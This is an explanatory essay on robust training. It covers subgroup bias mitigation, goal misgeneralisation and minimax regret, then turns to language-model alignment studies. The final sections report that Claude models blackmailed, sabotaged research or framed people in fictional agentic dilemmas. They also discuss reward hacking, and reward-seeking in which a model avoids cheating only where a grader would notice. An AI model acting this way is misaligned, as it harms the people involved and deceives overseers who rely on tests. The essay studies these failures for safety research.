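Developers often group the data by whichever attribute shows a gap in performance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires. The model treated these as signs of disease, and they appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images.

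Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. Each has a label, a misleading attribute A and a second attribute S that splits the data in half. In the training data, A matches the label for 95% of examples in one half and 80% in the other. In the test data, it matches for 50% in both halves. In their X-ray dataset, the label is fluid around the lungs, A is a pacemaker and S is the patient's sex. ERM's accuracy there fell from 89.8% on validation data resembling the training data to 65.9% on the test data. The validation gap between the sexes was 11.6 points, so grouping by sex would have seemed the obvious remedy.

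The figures below are test accuracies, averaged over the four datasets and over two methods, group DRO and equal sampling of groups:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse half of S | Gap between the halves, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| S and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| A and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| A, S and label | 79.2% | 2.0 |

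Grouping by S worked no better than grouping at random. Both did slightly worse than ERM, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Grouping by A and the label raised accuracy in the worse half of S by more than 7 points, even though those groups were defined without S.

This is because, in every mixture of the two halves of S, A matches the label for between 80% and 95% of examples, so the test distribution lies outside the ambiguity set. Reweighting by A and the label can lower the match to 50%, and adding S can reproduce the test distribution exactly. Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could get to the test distribution and found that this closeness correlated with performance at 0.73 to 0.97.

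Small mistakes in the groups mattered less. Splitting them more finely made no significant difference, and the benefit began to shrink only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong. This is a good reason to find the cause of a gap before choosing the groups. However, the researchers knew the cause and the test distribution because they had built in both. A developer can't group by chest drains if the records don't mention them.

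### Shifts inside a group

Even when training uses the right groups, a group may look different after deployment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this by changing only the smallest group in each dataset. In CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in the training photographs, but all of them do in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In a set of coloured digits, the smallest group is rotated by 90 degrees in the test.

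The paper compares group DRO with a new method that also allows for changes within groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Group DRO, no shift | Group DRO, shift | New method, no shift | New method, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, labels corrected | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

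On CelebA, group DRO's accuracy on the worst group, blond men, fell by almost 30 points. Blond men make up less than 1% of the data, so average accuracy stayed above 92%, and a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the drop.

At each training step, the new method takes the network's internal representation of each image just before the last layer, moves it a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and trains the network on the result. The maximum distance is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so small groups get more protection. The method updates the group weights as in group DRO.

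Moving the examples matters because reweighting can't create new ones. An ambiguity set defined by KL divergence from the training data contains only reweighted versions of that data, and none of the training photographs shows a blond man in glasses. Konti and colleagues also move the examples, but they change the inputs themselves and penalize the distance moved.

The guarantee covers any shift that moves each representation by no more than the allowed distance. This is a useful safety margin, but a developer can't use it to list which changes are covered. For example, it is hard to tell whether adding glasses to a face keeps its representation within that distance. The new method also still lost 18 points on CelebA.

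### Goals that training can't tell apart

An agent can also behave well in every common training context while pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, because it leads to the same behaviour in most training mazes. If the mouse learns the proxy goal, it will run to an empty corner when the cheese is somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose.

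Each maze is a level, which corresponds to a context. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

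The first theorem concerns training that comes within ε of the best average return. If α is at most ε, some policy meets this standard but is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where its true return falls more than βC short of the best. A policy that follows the proxy goal meets this standard because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

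The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best on *every* distribution over the levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A near-minimal policy therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and its average regret over any distribution of levels is also at most ε.

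Exact training on the average would also find a policy with zero regret if every level had some chance of appearing. The two objectives differ when a small error remains. An average shortfall of 0.01 allows total failure on 1% of levels, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.01 limits the shortfall on every level to 0.01.

This is still a guarantee over mixtures, but the list can include every maze a generator could produce, which is far more than anyone could write down. If the agent can't see everything relevant about its level, the guarantee also weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

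### What the adversary must be able to find

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two methods meant to minimise worst-case regret. Both methods store the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and train on them. The simpler method can store only randomly drawn levels. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels.

In the corner task, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, and avoided it only at about 10%. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. In a second task, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, ordinary training succeeded at 1%.

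In the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from experience. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so collecting every key is sensible, but distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests. ACCEL estimated regret as the best return so far on a level minus the agent's current return. The agent seldom did well by chance on distinguishing levels, so the best return so far was too low and the estimated regret was too small. With the true best return, computed by a graph algorithm, ACCEL generalised well in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

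The adversary must be able to reach levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal differ, but it doesn't need information about what the proxy goal is. If no such levels appeared in training, the simpler method could never store one, and ACCEL's standard edits couldn't create one. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese away from the corner prevented the failure even then. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels. This is easy to ensure when the task is to reach the cheese, but much harder when the task is to be honest or to follow a user's intentions.

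### Is the worst case the right target?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A failure is benign if the system is incompetent in a new situation, and malign if it competently pursues the wrong objective. If a single malign failure could do irreversible damage, good average performance isn't enough, however many contexts it covers.

Adversarial training is the most direct response. It searches for inputs where the model fails and then trains on them, as in the mazes. But when the search finds no failures, it may have covered the wrong inputs. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, ten times as much searching finds only about three more.

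Verification means trying to prove that no input in some large set leads to bad behaviour, so it doesn't depend on finding failures one by one. But it requires a precise definition of bad behaviour, and the proofs are very hard to produce for large networks.

Another approach, transparency, is to look inside the network for conditions that would make it fail. The argument is that competent behaviour has to use parts of the network that training has exercised, so the mechanism behind a malign failure should be visible on ordinary training data. However, if developers train away every problem they can see, any that remain may be ones nobody can recognise.

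Critics of worst-case training also question whether the minimax solution is worth having, since its worst failure may still be unacceptable. The developer needs an acceptable worst case, which is harder to achieve than an acceptable average and may be impossible.

Measuring regret partly answers this objection, because it leaves out errors that no model could avoid. Narrowing the requirement helps too. No model can answer every question correctly, but on every input, a model might be able to avoid deliberately harming its user, because a harmless response, such as a refusal, is usually available. Worst-case training seems most promising for narrow requirements like this one.

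Some developers may settle for knowing how often a model will fail. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) starts with a method that uses the worst scores in a small evaluation to forecast the worst in a large deployment. The forecast can be too low when the evaluation misses a rare type of failure. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the failure, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts misses it about 90% of the time, but a deployment of 30,000 prompts includes about three that trigger it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune models to make the forecasts more accurate, which worked in a password-guarding game and a small navigation task. They point out that a model's failures can be predictable without being rare or mild.

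### Transfer in language models

Evidence from Anthropic's Claude models shows how misleading success in a listed context can be. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
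|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same approach, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |

Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test can almost eliminate the misbehaviour the test measures. But such training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

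A different dataset transferred better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain. Training on it matched the best result in the table with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audit. This depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19%.

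In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of these texts resembled the test. These results are impressive, but they come from a developer testing its own models, and the audits cover a limited list of situations. The clearest lesson for a developer with limits to meet is to keep some contexts out of training, because once a model has trained on cases like the test, a good score is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

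Performance in the training contexts may not determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on separate sets of documents, each describing different values, then gave both models the same alignment fine-tuning. Each model generalised towards the values in its own documents.

Transfer also varies between models. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour in other areas. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect their synthetic data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

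### What varied training favours

Training on more varied contexts seems a natural way to improve transfer. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell faster when they varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools, even though the tools were useless in the training tasks.

But varied training favours any strategy that works everywhere, including unwanted ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours general strategies such as reward-seeking. As the number of environments grows, a trick that works in only one gets less reinforcement, while a strategy that works in all of them gets as much as before. An earlier toy model,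 *Physics of RL* (2026), has the same implication. In that model, the less likely an AI is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied training must be before such reasoning takes over.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-hacking model gets a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model works out what would earn a high reward and does it, which may be exactly what its designers intended. For example, it may decide not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice. Its loss could then be low in every training context, but its behaviour elsewhere would depend on what it believes about the grader.

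The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and that someone else, such as its users, preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. So the o3 result may not hold for every model or training run.

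If reward-seeking emerges, minimising worst-case regret won't necessarily remove it. Seeking the grader's reward is a proxy goal that shows up only in levels where the grader rewards the wrong behaviour. An adversary that measures regret with the same grader will find none in those levels, so the developer needs a more reliable source of feedback for them.
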